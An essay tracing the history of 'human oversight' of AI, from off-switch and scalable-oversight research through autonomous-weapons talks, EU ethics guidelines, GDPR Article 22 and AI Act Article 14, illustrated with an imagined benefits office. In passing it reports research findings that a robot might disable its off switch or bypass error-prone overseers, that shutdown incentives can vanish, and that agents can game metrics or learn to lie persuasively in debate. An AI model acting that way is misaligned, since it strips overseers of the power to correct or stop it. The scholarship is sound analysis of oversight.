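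Designers cannot avoid this by making the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot that knows nothing about what people want is useless to them. The human is valuable in this game because pressing the switch is evidence about U. If the robot treated the press as a random event, it would have no reason to wait for it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that the human is the only source of such evidence in their model. If there were another source, the robot might do best to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

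A robot playing this game would bypass caseworkers who added more errors than they caught, if all errors were equally serious. European data protection law did not make oversight conditional in this way, because the right in Article 15 did not depend on who made fewer mistakes.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the original off-switch result to any set of beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2018) showed that programmers' mistakes in setting up what the robot is uncertain about can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. This is a serious objection because such mistakes are the main reason for wanting an off switch.

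### A budget for human attention

The term "scalable oversight" dates from the same period. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed five research problems about accidents in machine learning. One of them, scalable oversight, was how to make a system behave safely with "limited access to the true objective function", meaning the measure of what its designers actually want. The name was not quite settled, since the abstract calls the problem "scalable supervision".

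"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses the example of a robot that cleans an office. The designers want to know how happy a user would be with the result after inspecting it for a few hours. If training took 10,000 practice runs, inspecting each one for three hours would take 30,000 hours, or about fifteen years of full-time work. The designers therefore have to rely on signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. But a robot can score well on that measure by covering the mess.

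Amodei and colleagues discussed how to use a "limited oversight budget" more efficiently. Their main suggestion built on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The agent would see its reward on only a small fraction of runs, although the designers would judge it on all of them. A cleaning agent might learn from a few detailed inspections that the answer to "is the room clean?" usually predicts the full verdict, and later that visible dirt is a clue that is easier to check and often works. As a first test, they proposed showing simple agents their reward on a random 10% of runs to see whether they learned nearly as fast. They also suggested that people could supply general rules or overall statistics instead of judging single cases, or that an agent could learn to direct sub-agents while receiving its own reward only rarely.

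In this version of the problem, it is impractical to consult people often, but the paper assumes that they can recognise a good result if they have enough time. Later definitions are about supervising systems that may be more capable than their supervisors. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, write that the researchers who framed scalable oversight anticipated AI output beyond human comprehension, and cite work from 2016 and 2018. That seems right for the 2018 work, but the 2016 example is a cleaning robot, whose user can easily understand the result.

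### Amplification and debate

In 2018 Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed iterated amplification, a method for training AI models on tasks that people cannot judge directly. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of an AI model and combines the answers. Developers then train the model to produce the combined answer by itself. The person repeats the process with the improved model, which can help with harder questions.

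Suppose a manager at the benefits office wants to know whether the system wrongly refused anyone in the past month. At 1,000 claims a day over 20 working days, that is about 20,000 files. The manager could ask a separate copy of the model about each batch of 100 files, and those copies could pass individual files to further copies. The manager would then read 200 short answers. This works only if the question can be split without losing important information, and a pattern of unfair refusals might not be visible in any single file.

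Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in the same year. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a human judge decides which system was more truthful and useful. In the benefits office, one system might defend a refusal because the claimant's income was too high, and the other might reply that the income figure includes the same payslip twice. The judge could then check one payslip instead of the whole file. The proposal rests on the hope that it is harder to defend a lie than to expose one. If a system can reliably persuade the judge of a lie, training will reward lying.

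Both proposals address Bainbridge's difficulty by breaking a decision that people cannot follow into smaller ones that they can. They depend on people judging the smaller decisions well, which was largely untested in 2018. The first amplification experiments used an algorithm in place of a person, so they did not test this.

### The overseer as a source of data

That substitution makes sense if the human's job is to supply a training signal. An operator in Sheridan's sense watches a process and intervenes, whereas in the 2016 definition and the 2018 proposals, people provide judgements that shape the model before anyone relies on it. Any other reliable source of the same judgements would work as well. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism of research methods in *Studying People to Study AI*. They write that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models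 on people's ratings, treats the human as a training signal, and that scalable oversight research treats its human participants as parts of an evaluation pipeline.

The older meaning, people's power to stop a system, survives in corrigibility, which *Human Control* (2023) describes as following a human overseer's instructions without improperly influencing them. But both meanings turned oversight into a property of the machine, either whether it accepts correction or whether it learns the right thing from scarce feedback.

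The person affected by the system almost entirely disappeared from the discussion. In the cleaning example, the robot should throw away candy wrappers but keep a stray phone, because it might belong to somebody. Occasionally asking people whether they have lost anything provides a check on the robot's training. The phone's owner can provide information, but has no way to complain or get the phone back.

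Bostrom's account included institutions in a small way, through the sponsor and its employees, but later models mostly reduced them to a programmer or a single human. *The Off-Switch Game* distinguishes the designer from the customer, but it also allows its one human to represent the entire human race at the extreme, which leaves no room for people who disagree about U. None of these models specifies who appoints the overseer or who could remove them.

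Amodei and colleagues narrowed the problem because they thought that discussing extreme scenarios could become needlessly speculative, and they wanted problems that researchers could start testing at once. They listed privacy, fairness, transparency and policy as related work with "both urgency and great promise", but put a thorough review of it outside their scope. Soares and colleagues also narrowed the problem, choosing to study a button because they could write down equations for it.

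There is also a good argument for studying the machine first, since a court ruling or a regulator's order achieves little if the system resists the engineers who have to carry it out. This matters less for a system that anyone can unplug. Critics suspect that safety researchers' choice of problems also reflects who the researchers were. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, report that many AI ethicists see safety researchers as a homogeneous group that overlooks social problems, though they warn that the picture of two opposed camps is a caricature.

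Even so, the narrowing had a drawback. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the original five problems with real cases to find what the framework misses. It notes that the 2016 list sorts accidents by where they arise in the technical design process. A researcher who used that list to diagnose the benefits office would have no heading for the choice to give each caseworker 200 claims a day, because that is a staffing decision.

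## AI ethics: from weapons talks to the EU's ethics guidelines, 2012 to 2020

While safety researchers were asking whether a machine would resist correction, diplomats, campaigners and philosophers were arguing about who should be responsible for what a machine does, starting with weapons.

### Meaningful human control

In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. It classified weapons by the human's place in the engineers' loop. A weapon with a human in the loop could attack only on a person's command, while one with a human on the loop could attack by itself unless a person overrode it. The same month, the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, which required weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

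Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, proposed in 2013 that the test should instead be whether people have "meaningful human control" over each individual attack. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes explained the idea in a 2016 briefing paper for the group, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*. They thought most people would reject a machine that used force with no human control, and that a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer says so, without understanding the situation, is not really in control either. That person is in the loop by the definition in *Losing Humanity*, but the word "meaningful" was meant to rule such cases out.

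The United States preferred the term "judgment" to "control". In a working paper for the 2018 talks, its delegation pointed out that an operator could control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise hardly any judgment, by reflexively approving each recommended strike. It also argued that automation can help a weapon do what the commander intended, as when a guided missile hits its target more reliably than an unguided one. On this view, a person could exercise judgment well before an attack and leave the rest to the machine. Article 36 also used the example of an operator who merely presses a button, but to show that a human's presence does not amount to control.

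The talks took place in Geneva from 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. That made the vagueness of "meaningful human control" useful. A government that wanted a ban could take the phrase to forbid any weapon that picks its own targets, while one with automatic missile defences could take it to allow those defences, because an officer had decided where and when to switch them on. Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar, noted in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016) that the phrase had wide support although nobody agreed on what it required.

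In 2019 the states adopted eleven guiding principles. These keep humans responsible for decisions to use weapons, but they refer to "human-machine interaction", which can take various forms, instead of "meaningful human control". By the end of 2020 there was no treaty and no agreed definition. "Meaningful human control" had worked as a boundary object only in a weak sense, because the states had mainly agreed to hold further meetings, while the contributors to the Berkeley museum had built a collection together.

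### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers tried to supply the missing definition. The best-known attempt is *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven of Delft University of Technology. It builds on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people control an action if the process that leads to it responds to reasons and is their own. The paper turns this idea into two conditions for a system that includes both people and machines.

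1. **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
2. **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system can understand what it is capable of and what effects it may have, and can also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

Under tracing, a person can be responsible for an outcome because of something they did earlier. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a pedestrian, but we still blame the driver for deciding to drink and drive. Similarly, the person who answers for a machine need not be watching when it goes wrong.

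Suppose the benefits office requires claimants to send a payslip within 14 days, and the law excuses anyone with a good reason for being late. A claimant spends three weeks in hospital and sends the payslip on day 22 with a letter from the ward. The AI system processes the date but not the letter and recommends refusal, and a caseworker signs the refusal.

This arrangement fails the tracking condition because being in hospital is a legally relevant reason, yet it made no difference to the result. We can test for this by changing only that reason. If the office gets the same refusal with and without the hospital letter, the system does not track it. The caseworker could have taken the hospital stay into account but had 2.4 minutes and didn't open the attachment.

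It probably fails on tracing too, because tracing requires one person both to understand the system and to recognize their responsibility for what it does. The caseworker knows that people will hold them responsible for the refusal but doesn't know how the system treats late documents. An engineer at the provider knows how it treats them but regards the refusals as the office's business. The manager who bought the system knows neither how it treats late documents nor that people will hold them responsible for the refusals.

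The office could fix this without asking for more signatures. The provider could make the system recognise letters explaining a delay and send those claims to a person with time to read them. The manager could learn how the system handles late documents, check a sample of refusals each month and accept responsibility for the results. If this also worked for the other relevant reasons, the office might meet both conditions while paying most claims with no human involved. So on this account, having a human in the loop is neither sufficient nor necessary for meaningful human control.

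Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the system to respond to the *relevant* moral reasons, but their account leaves out the politics of deciding which reasons those are. A system tuned to refuse doubtful claims would do very well at tracking the reasons of a minister who wants to cut spending, and the claimants might not get a say in which reasons count. Tracing can also be too easy to satisfy on paper. An organisation can train a manager, get a signature and call that person responsible, while leaving them little power to change anything.

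### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named that last danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone the roles are reversed, and a human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technical system. The blame usually falls on the nearest person, who may have had very little control.

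One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The co-pilot who was flying raised the nose, and the aircraft lost lift and stalled. It hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected. The French investigators found that the crew never recognised the stall, but also that they had not been trained to fly manually at high altitude with unreliable speed readings, and that the stall warning was confusing. It stopped when the measured speed became very low, so lowering the nose, the correct response, could set it off again.

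Bainbridge had described most of this in 1983. The automation did the routine flying, then handed control back at the worst moment to pilots who had had little practice. Even so, many public accounts blamed pilot error. Koulu (2020), in *Human Control over Automation*, highlights Elish's point that under aviation certification standards, only mechanical failure counted as a fault in the aircraft, so when pilot and computer shared control and no part had broken, only the pilot was left to blame.

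Elish did not claim that the pilots made no mistakes, and a few accidents chosen to illustrate the idea do not establish how often operators are blamed for failures they could hardly have prevented. But the case does show how a rule can lead to such blame without anyone intending it. The benefits office has created the same conditions, since every wrong refusal has a caseworker's name on it but not the name of whoever decided that 200 claims a day was reasonable.

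The French legislators in 1977 feared that officials would use the computer to avoid responsibility. Elish's concern was that organisations and manufacturers could use the operator in the same way. Requiring a named human deals with the first problem but may make the second worse.

By about 2019, ethicists had a fairly distinctive meaning of oversight, although many of them preferred the word "control". Its purpose was to ensure that someone could fairly be held responsible for what the system did, which required that person to have real understanding and power. The overseer could be an operator, a commander, a designer or a manager, and could act long before the outcome. Safety researchers cared much more about whether the machine accepted correction than about whether a particular person deserved blame.

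### Two versions of the EU guidelines

The European Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018 and asked its 52 members for ethics guidelines and policy recommendations. The group released the *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 18 December 2018. On 8 April 2019 it presented the final *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, which the Commission published. The group rewrote nearly everything it said about oversight between the two versions.

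| | Draft, December 2018 | Final guidelines, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the requirement | "Governance of AI Autonomy (Human oversight)" | "Human agency and oversight" |
| Place in the list | Fourth of ten, in alphabetical order | First of seven |
| Whose autonomy the oversight passage concerns | The machine's | The human's |
| Human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, human-in-command | Absent from the passage | All three, with definitions |
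| When to test more and govern more strictly | "the greater degree of autonomy that is given to an AI system" | "the less oversight a human can exercise over an AI system" |
| Scarce feedback | Systems must still behave as intended when feedback becomes sparser | Not in the passage |
| Autonomous weapons | Can lack "meaningful human control" | Phrase removed |
| Long-term risks | Examples in the main text, each with an explanatory footnote | Examples in a single footnote, which adds that many people think them unrealistic |

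The change in the meaning of "autonomy" altered what oversight was for. In the draft, autonomy in this requirement meant how independently a system works, and oversight was a way to govern that independence. A footnote set out five levels, from a program that only reacts to inputs up to one that has to understand the rules and conventions of its surroundings. These levels mostly describe the machine's internal workings, whereas Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels describe how much is left for the human to do. Human autonomy had a separate requirement, sixth in the list, mainly about manipulation and respecting a user's preferences.

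In the final version, the group explained that oversight helps to ensure that an AI system "does not undermine human autonomy or causes other adverse effects". It also gave human autonomy as the first of its four ethical principles, and wrote there that respecting it means securing human oversight of work processes. Oversight had become a protection for people's self-determination, though the "other adverse effects" kept the purpose wide. (The AI Act later changed the stated purpose again, to preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.)

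The move from fourth place to first is weaker evidence of higher priority than it seems, because the draft listed the requirements alphabetically and the group described them all as equally important in both versions.

The sentence about testing shows the shift most clearly. The draft called for more testing and stricter governance when a system had more autonomy, while the final version called for them when people could exercise less oversight over it. The final version was better in this respect, because a system with little autonomy can still be hard to oversee. The benefits system reads a form and recommends one of two outcomes, so the draft would not have called for much on the ground of autonomy. But five people with 2.4 minutes per claim can exercise very little oversight, which is a reason for stricter governance under the final wording.

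The draft's sentence on sparser feedback, however, describes much the same problem as the "limited oversight budget" in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The draft gives no source for the sentence. After April 2019, the EU's experts no longer included this problem in what they meant by human oversight.

### Three terms and what they cover

The draft had described oversight in general terms. It called for more or earlier human intervention where a system has more impact on society, and said that people who use a system at work should be free to depart from its recommendation. The final version instead defined three arrangements, but its definitions do not quite match the ones that engineers and weapons experts used.

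The group defined human-in-the-loop as the "capability for human intervention in every decision cycle", and added that this is often neither possible nor desirable. This definition doesn't require a person to act in each cycle, whereas in *Losing Humanity* a weapon with a human in the loop waits for a command. A benefits system that paid or refused every claim after a day unless a caseworker objected would seem to meet the group's definition, because a caseworker could intervene in each case. Such a system is at level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the usual example of human-on-the-loop.

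The group used "human-on-the-loop" to mean that people can intervene while the system is being designed and can monitor it in operation. The weapons experts used the term to mean that people can override a machine as it runs. Under the group's definition, the provider's engineers would count as overseers even if they never see a claim.

Human-in-command is the broadest of the three terms. It covers the ability to oversee a system's overall activity, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and to decide when and how to use it, or whether to use it at all. Only this term includes the power to reject a system altogether, which in the benefits office would belong to the head of the office or a minister. The European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body of employers, trade unions and other groups, had called for a human-in-command approach in a 2017 opinion drafted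 by Catelijne Muller, who was also a member of the expert group.

The group also wanted public enforcers to be able to exercise oversight within their mandate. One short passage therefore covered four different activities: a caseworker checking a claim, an engineer changing a design, a minister cancelling a contract and a regulator inspecting the office. An organisation could choose whichever suited it, but weaker oversight called for stronger safeguards elsewhere.

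The claimant is not an overseer under any of the three definitions. People affected by a decision appear under accountability, the seventh requirement, which includes accessible ways to get redress. The draft illustrated this with a case similar to a benefits claim, in which a system misreads a medicine claim and wrongly refuses to reimburse it. The group thought money might make up for that, but that a victim of discrimination might care at least as much about an explanation and an apology. This is sensible, but redress comes after the harm and is not part of oversight.

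### How 52 people agreed

Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group for the Commission, describes the drafting in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The members included academics, companies, consumer organisations and trade unions. They had six months to produce a draft and three more to revise it, and over 500 people commented during the public consultation. The group's rules called for consensus, with a vote only if that failed. All the members signed and nobody used the right to add a dissenting opinion, although a note on the first page said that not every member agreed with every statement.

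The members gradually found what Smuha calls a shared language. Smuha's example is "bias", which has different connotations for a computer scientist and an ethicist. "Oversight" would have been at least as good an example. The members' biggest quarrel was about whether to mention artificial general intelligence (AI able to do any intellectual task that a human can) and artificial moral agents as risks, and it lasted until the final hour of the final meeting.

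In its draft, the group wrote that its passage on long-term concerns had been "highly controversial" and asked the public for help. It warned in a footnote that a system that builds ever more capable successors might lose its alignment with human values, even if its designers had been careful. In the final version, the group kept a short passage on long-term concerns near the end and called for regular assessments of them, but did not specify the concerns in the main text.

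Petitjean's press report from just before publication, *"Prudent" guidelines on ethical dimension of artificial intelligence*, gives a different list of the most controversial questions about the draft: explanations, opt-outs, lethal weapons and scoring systems. The two accounts are compatible, since the public and the group's members may have argued about different things. Neither account mentions human oversight, although the group had changed that requirement's name, purpose and contents. The changes apparently caused no dispute that anyone thought worth recording.

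According to Smuha, members' opinions on the most disputed points often did not follow the lines between stakeholder groups. The treatment of long-term risks, too, does not look like a defeat of safety researchers by ethicists. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher and one of the group's few professional ethicists, complained in *Der Tagesspiegel* that the guidelines ignored these risks. The safety community also had at least one sympathiser in the group, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a funder of AI safety research. We can't tell from his membership what he argued for or whether it changed the text.

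The argument was also about whether certain future systems were a real risk. It did not cover what human oversight would have to achieve if they were. Even in the draft, the footnote on self-improving AI and the requirement on human oversight were in different chapters, two pages apart, and neither referred to the other. If the group had kept all the draft's text on long-term risks, its definition of oversight would still have assumed a system that people can understand and stop.

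Access Now, a digital rights organisation, raised a different objection in *Laying down the law on AI*, co-written by Fanny Hidvegi, who was a member of the group that wrote the guidelines. It welcomed them as a first step but complained that industry had too much influence, because the Commission had appointed a majority of business representatives and only a handful from civil society. Smuha answers that consensus stopped any one stakeholder group from imposing its views. That is true, but consensus also makes it hard to keep a sentence that a large group of members dislikes, and it favours wording that everyone can accept for their own reasons. The Geneva talks also worked by consensus, with a similar result.

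### Koulu's warning

Riikka Koulu, a legal scholar at the University of Helsinki, published two articles in 2020 on what this wording might lead to. The first, *Human Control over Automation*, examines the final guidelines and two Commission policy papers from 2018 and 2019. Koulu reasoned that proposing a human who watches the machine as the solution presupposes that the machine is the source of the problem.

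The language of the documents supports this reading. The documents present AI systems as the actors, which might deceive, manipulate or "herd" people, and hardly mention the developers who build the systems or the organisations that buy them. The human overseer appears only as an abstraction. Koulu found no discussion of how overseers would do the job, what should make them intervene or what expertise they would need.

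Koulu traces this picture to a list that the psychologist Paul Fitts drew up in 1951 for air traffic control. Fitts thought that humans were better at judgement and improvisation, and machines at speed and repetition, so designers should divide the work accordingly. Later research, including Bainbridge's, found that people are bad at monitoring, the job this division tends to leave them. Koulu argues that the EU documents kept the division and ignored the later findings.

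Koulu predicted that once oversight became a legal concept, with rights and duties attached, lawyers could argue about how to apply it but would find it much harder to argue that it does not work. This was a reason to raise the problem in 2020 rather than later. Koulu was warning about what science and technology studies calls closure, the point at which people treat a debate as settled.

In *Proceduralizing control and discretion*, Koulu (2020) examines human oversight in courts and public offices and asks why lawmakers find it so attractive. Oversight fits institutions that already rely on human decision-makers. It is also easy to build into software and verify, because the software can record that somebody pressed a button or ticked a box. Koulu fears that oversight could therefore become a value in itself, "an empty procedural shell" that justifies automation without protecting anyone's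 rights.

The Commission's White Paper on AI, from February 2020, gave an example close to the imagined benefits office. It suggested, as one form of oversight, that only a human could reject an application for social security. The office could prove compliance by logging a signature and time for each refusal, but the log would look the same whether or not the caseworker had read the hospital letter.

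To work out what human oversight should contain, Koulu looked at what human decision-makers contribute to law. She pointed to discretion, the freedom to treat an exceptional case differently, and to the encounter, in which people get to speak and feel heard. The caseworkers in our office have a little discretion in theory and almost none in practice, and they never meet a claimant. The people who designed the system now make most of the real choices. Koulu suspected that renaming caseworkers "overseers" could speed up this loss, because it would look as if a human were still deciding.

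Koulu acknowledged that courts and agencies already handled many routine cases with standard solutions, and that internal guidelines had long limited what officials could decide. A human who follows a checklist also offers little of an encounter. This weakens the case for having a human in every decision and gives more reason to find out which decisions need one.

Both articles analyse texts and draw on other people's research. Koulu did not observe overseers at work, and most of the research on monitoring came from cockpits and control rooms, so it was unclear how far it applied to public offices. The articles show that somebody had identified the weak assumption before it became law, but not that the assumption was false.

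### What the defenders could answer

Some of Koulu's criticism was too strong. The claim that the guidelines imply that ethical AI needs only human control is hard to reconcile with their other six requirements, which include technical safety, transparency and accountability. The group also wrote that human intervention in every decision is often undesirable, and that weaker oversight calls for more testing. It attached questions for organisations to ask themselves about who the human in control was, when and with what tools that person could intervene, and whether there were safeguards against automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system.

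A defender could add that the guidelines were not meant to be final, and that the group's members called them a starting point for discussion. The Commission had asked for voluntary guidance, so Smuha argues that it makes little sense to blame the group because the guidelines were not binding. The members had wanted to test the list of questions before releasing it but ran out of time, so they persuaded the Commission to run a pilot afterwards. In June 2019 the group also published policy recommendations, in which it called for considering binding rules, including mandatory oversight before high-impact systems come into use.

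The pilot ran from 26 June to 1 December 2019, and the group published a revised list in July 2020. The new list was better in one respect, because it included a question about whether the human overseers had received specific training. This kind of correction would count against the claim that the meaning of human oversight had become fixed too early.

But the pilot could not have tested the assumption that worried Koulu. According to the European Commission, organisations gave feedback through a survey, interviews and an online forum. They could report that a question was unclear or did not suit their sector. Nobody measured whether a person in the loop noticed a wrong decision. The three definitions were essentially unchanged after the pilot.

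The group's recommendations on human oversight also became part of official policy. The Commission issued its own communication on 8 April 2019, the day the guidelines came out, and Koulu found that it repeated those recommendations almost word for word. The pilot began eleven weeks later.

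## EU law: from a right against automated decisions to a design duty, 2016 to 2024

In 2020, Koulu warned that human oversight would be harder to question once it became a legal concept. By then the EU already had one binding rule that called for human involvement and was preparing another. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, protects people from decisions that a machine makes alone. Article 14 of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to build certain AI systems so that people can oversee them.

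### What "solely" covers

Article 22 of the GDPR replaced Article 15 of the 1995 Directive and kept its main idea. Article 22 gives people a right against decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. (The Commission had refused the consent exception in 1992.) An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

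Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems*, point out that this creates two jobs for a human. The first is to take part before the decision is made, as the caseworkers in the benefits office do, which keeps the decision outside Article 22. The second is to step in afterwards, on request, when an exception has allowed the organisation to automate the decision.

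The rights to human intervention and to "meaningful information about the logic involved" belong to people who face an automated decision. If a caseworker's signature means the decision no longer counts as automated, the claimant loses these rights, even if the caseworker didn't open the file. Claimants may not know this has happened because, as Lazcoz and de Hert note, the GDPR gives them no right to learn about the human in the loop.

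Whether a human signature takes a decision outside Article 22 depends on what the signer does. In 2017 the EU's data protection authorities said in joint guidance that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and that the person overseeing a decision must have the authority and competence to change it. On this reading, a decision still falls under Article 22 if a caseworker signs whatever the system recommends. The guidance clarified the word "solely", whose meaning had been in doubt since 1995, but it was not binding, and Lazcoz and de Hert still found meaningful intervention hard to define.

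Lawyers also disagreed about whether Article 22 is a ban or a right that people have to claim. Suppose the office removed its caseworkers and three of the day's 1,000 claimants objected. The office would need an exception for only those three decisions if Article 22 is a right, but for all 1,000 if it is a ban. The authorities' guidance and most legal scholars treated it as a ban, though Luca Tosoni argued that it is a right.

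For several years this argument was mostly theoretical. Article 15 had been rarely enforced and easy to get around, and some lawyers called it a second-class right. Article 22 was somewhat more effective. In 2021 the Italian data protection authority fined Foodinho, a food delivery company, €2.6 million, partly because it had not provided the required safeguards for riders managed by its algorithms. According to *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024), the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found in April 2023 that several processes at the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola were automated decisions, including assigning rides, calculating prices and deactivating the accounts of drivers suspected of fraud.

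### When a score is a decision

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, got its first chance to interpret Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023), as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes. The case is usually called SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, whom the Court calls OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase some of it. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but said the factors and their weights were trade secrets. It also said it decided nothing, because its customers chose whether to lend.

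The Court set out three conditions for Article 22 to apply: there must be a decision, based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. It considered the effects significant because the referring German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The Court of Justice concluded that when a lender draws strongly on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision.

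The Court rejected the narrower reading mainly because it would leave a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring to OQ, and the bank generally could not because it didn't have the information. Companies could then avoid Article 22 by splitting the work between them. The Court also answered the question of whether Article 22 is a ban by calling it a "prohibition in principle", which applies even if nobody invokes it.

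However, the judgment left the meaning of "solely" largely open. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling, so the Court did not have to say how much a bank employee must contribute for a decision to no longer be solely automated. It looked instead at how strongly the bank's decision depended on the score.

That test could apply to the benefits office. If the system's recommendation to refuse nearly always leads to a refusal, a court might treat the recommendation as the decision, regardless of who signs it. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that, on the day of the judgment, the Hamburg data protection authority similarly compared credit agencies with AI systems that prepare decisions for others. But unlike SCHUFA, the office both runs the system and makes the final decision, so a claimant knows whom to ask, and the gap that worried the Court is smaller.

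How often the caseworkers follow the system shows how much the outcome depends on it, but not whether anyone is overseeing it. If they follow it on 990 claims out of 1,000, they might be signing without looking, or they might be checking carefully and finding that the system is right 99% of the time.

### How the wording of Article 14 changed

The AI Act grew out of the Commission's White Paper of February 2020, in which the Commission listed several forms of human oversight. A person could validate each result before it took effect, or review it afterwards. A person could also monitor the system as it ran and intervene or switch it off. Or the designers could build in limits and have the system, for example, hand over to a person when it reached one. The appropriate form would depend on the system's intended use and its possible effects on people. Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements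 for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, observe that all of these measures were fairly demanding.

The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 listed what a person overseeing a high-risk system should be able to do, and left the provider to find measures that would make this possible. It did not prescribe any of the expert group's three approaches (human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command), and Article 14 does not use those terms.

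The national governments, negotiating in the Council, softened the list early. In a January redraft, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), the French presidency said it wanted to clarify that the technical requirements fall on the provider and to ensure that they are "not too excessive". The Parliament adopted its own amendments in June 2023. The table compares the Commission's wording with the final text and includes some proposals made in between.

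| Subject | Commission, 2021 | Proposed in between | Final text, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What overseers must understand | "Fully" understand the system's capacities and limitations | | "Properly" understand the "relevant" ones |
| Faults | Detect and address signs of them "as soon as possible" | | Monitor the system with a view to detecting and addressing them; no mention of speed |
| How far the listed abilities must go | "As appropriate to the circumstances" | Council presidency: add "proportionate" | "As appropriate and proportionate" |
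| How much oversight a system needs | No general rule in the article | | "Commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" |
| Stopping the system | A "stop" button or similar procedure | Parliament: no interference if it increases risk or harms performance | A "stop" button or similar that brings the system to a safe halt; no such exception |
| What oversight protects | Health, safety and fundamental rights | Parliament: add the environment | Health, safety and fundamental rights |
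| Biometric identification | Two people confirm a match | Council presidency: they do so "separately" | Two competent, trained people with authority do so separately, with exceptions |
| What overseers get from the user of the system | No list in the article | Parliament: "necessary resources" | "Necessary support" (in Article 26) |

Some of the softer wording did not make the law worse. Nobody fully understands a large neural network, so a duty to enable caseworkers to understand one fully would have been impossible to meet, and authorities would probably have ignored it. The word "proportionate" is more worrying, because Article 14 applies only to systems the Act already classifies as high-risk, and Griesel and Matschak doubt that so much flexibility is appropriate for such systems.

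Parliament's rejected exception on stopping a system concerned whether people or machines should have final authority, a question engineers had left open in 1983. Under the final text, overseers must be able to override or reverse the output "in any particular situation", but the legislature did not ask whether their interventions would help. Some aircraft makers let the pilot override the automation, while others let the automation override the pilot to prevent human error. The robot in *The Off-Switch Game* would also bypass a human who made too many mistakes.

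### What the provider and the office must do

The benefits office's system counts as high-risk because a public authority uses it to assess who is eligible for essential benefits. Its provider must design it so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both when the office uses the system as intended and when it misuses it in a foreseeable way. The provider can build measures into the system or identify measures for the office to carry out. In either case, it must supply the system in such a way that the overseers are able to do five things:

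1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
2. remain aware of automation bias;
3. interpret its output correctly;
4. decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. intervene, or stop it safely.

The second item puts into binding law the Commission's 1992 worry about officials deferring to computers, which suggests that lawmakers had not simply forgotten the problem. But a provider might try to satisfy it with an on-screen warning, and people can know about automation bias and still be subject to it. Parliament wanted providers to make sure overseers were specifically aware of the risk. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a table from the negotiations that November, leaves this duty out of the draft agreement. Griesel and Matschak think it survived in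 modified form in the general duty to ensure that staff know enough about AI. For a provider, that general duty covers its own staff and others who operate systems on its behalf.

The other four items cover what overseers can do, not what they actually do. This makes Article 14 a design duty, which the provider must meet before selling the system, when no caseworker has yet used it on real cases. An override button helps a caseworker only if they have time to find out that the recommendation is wrong.

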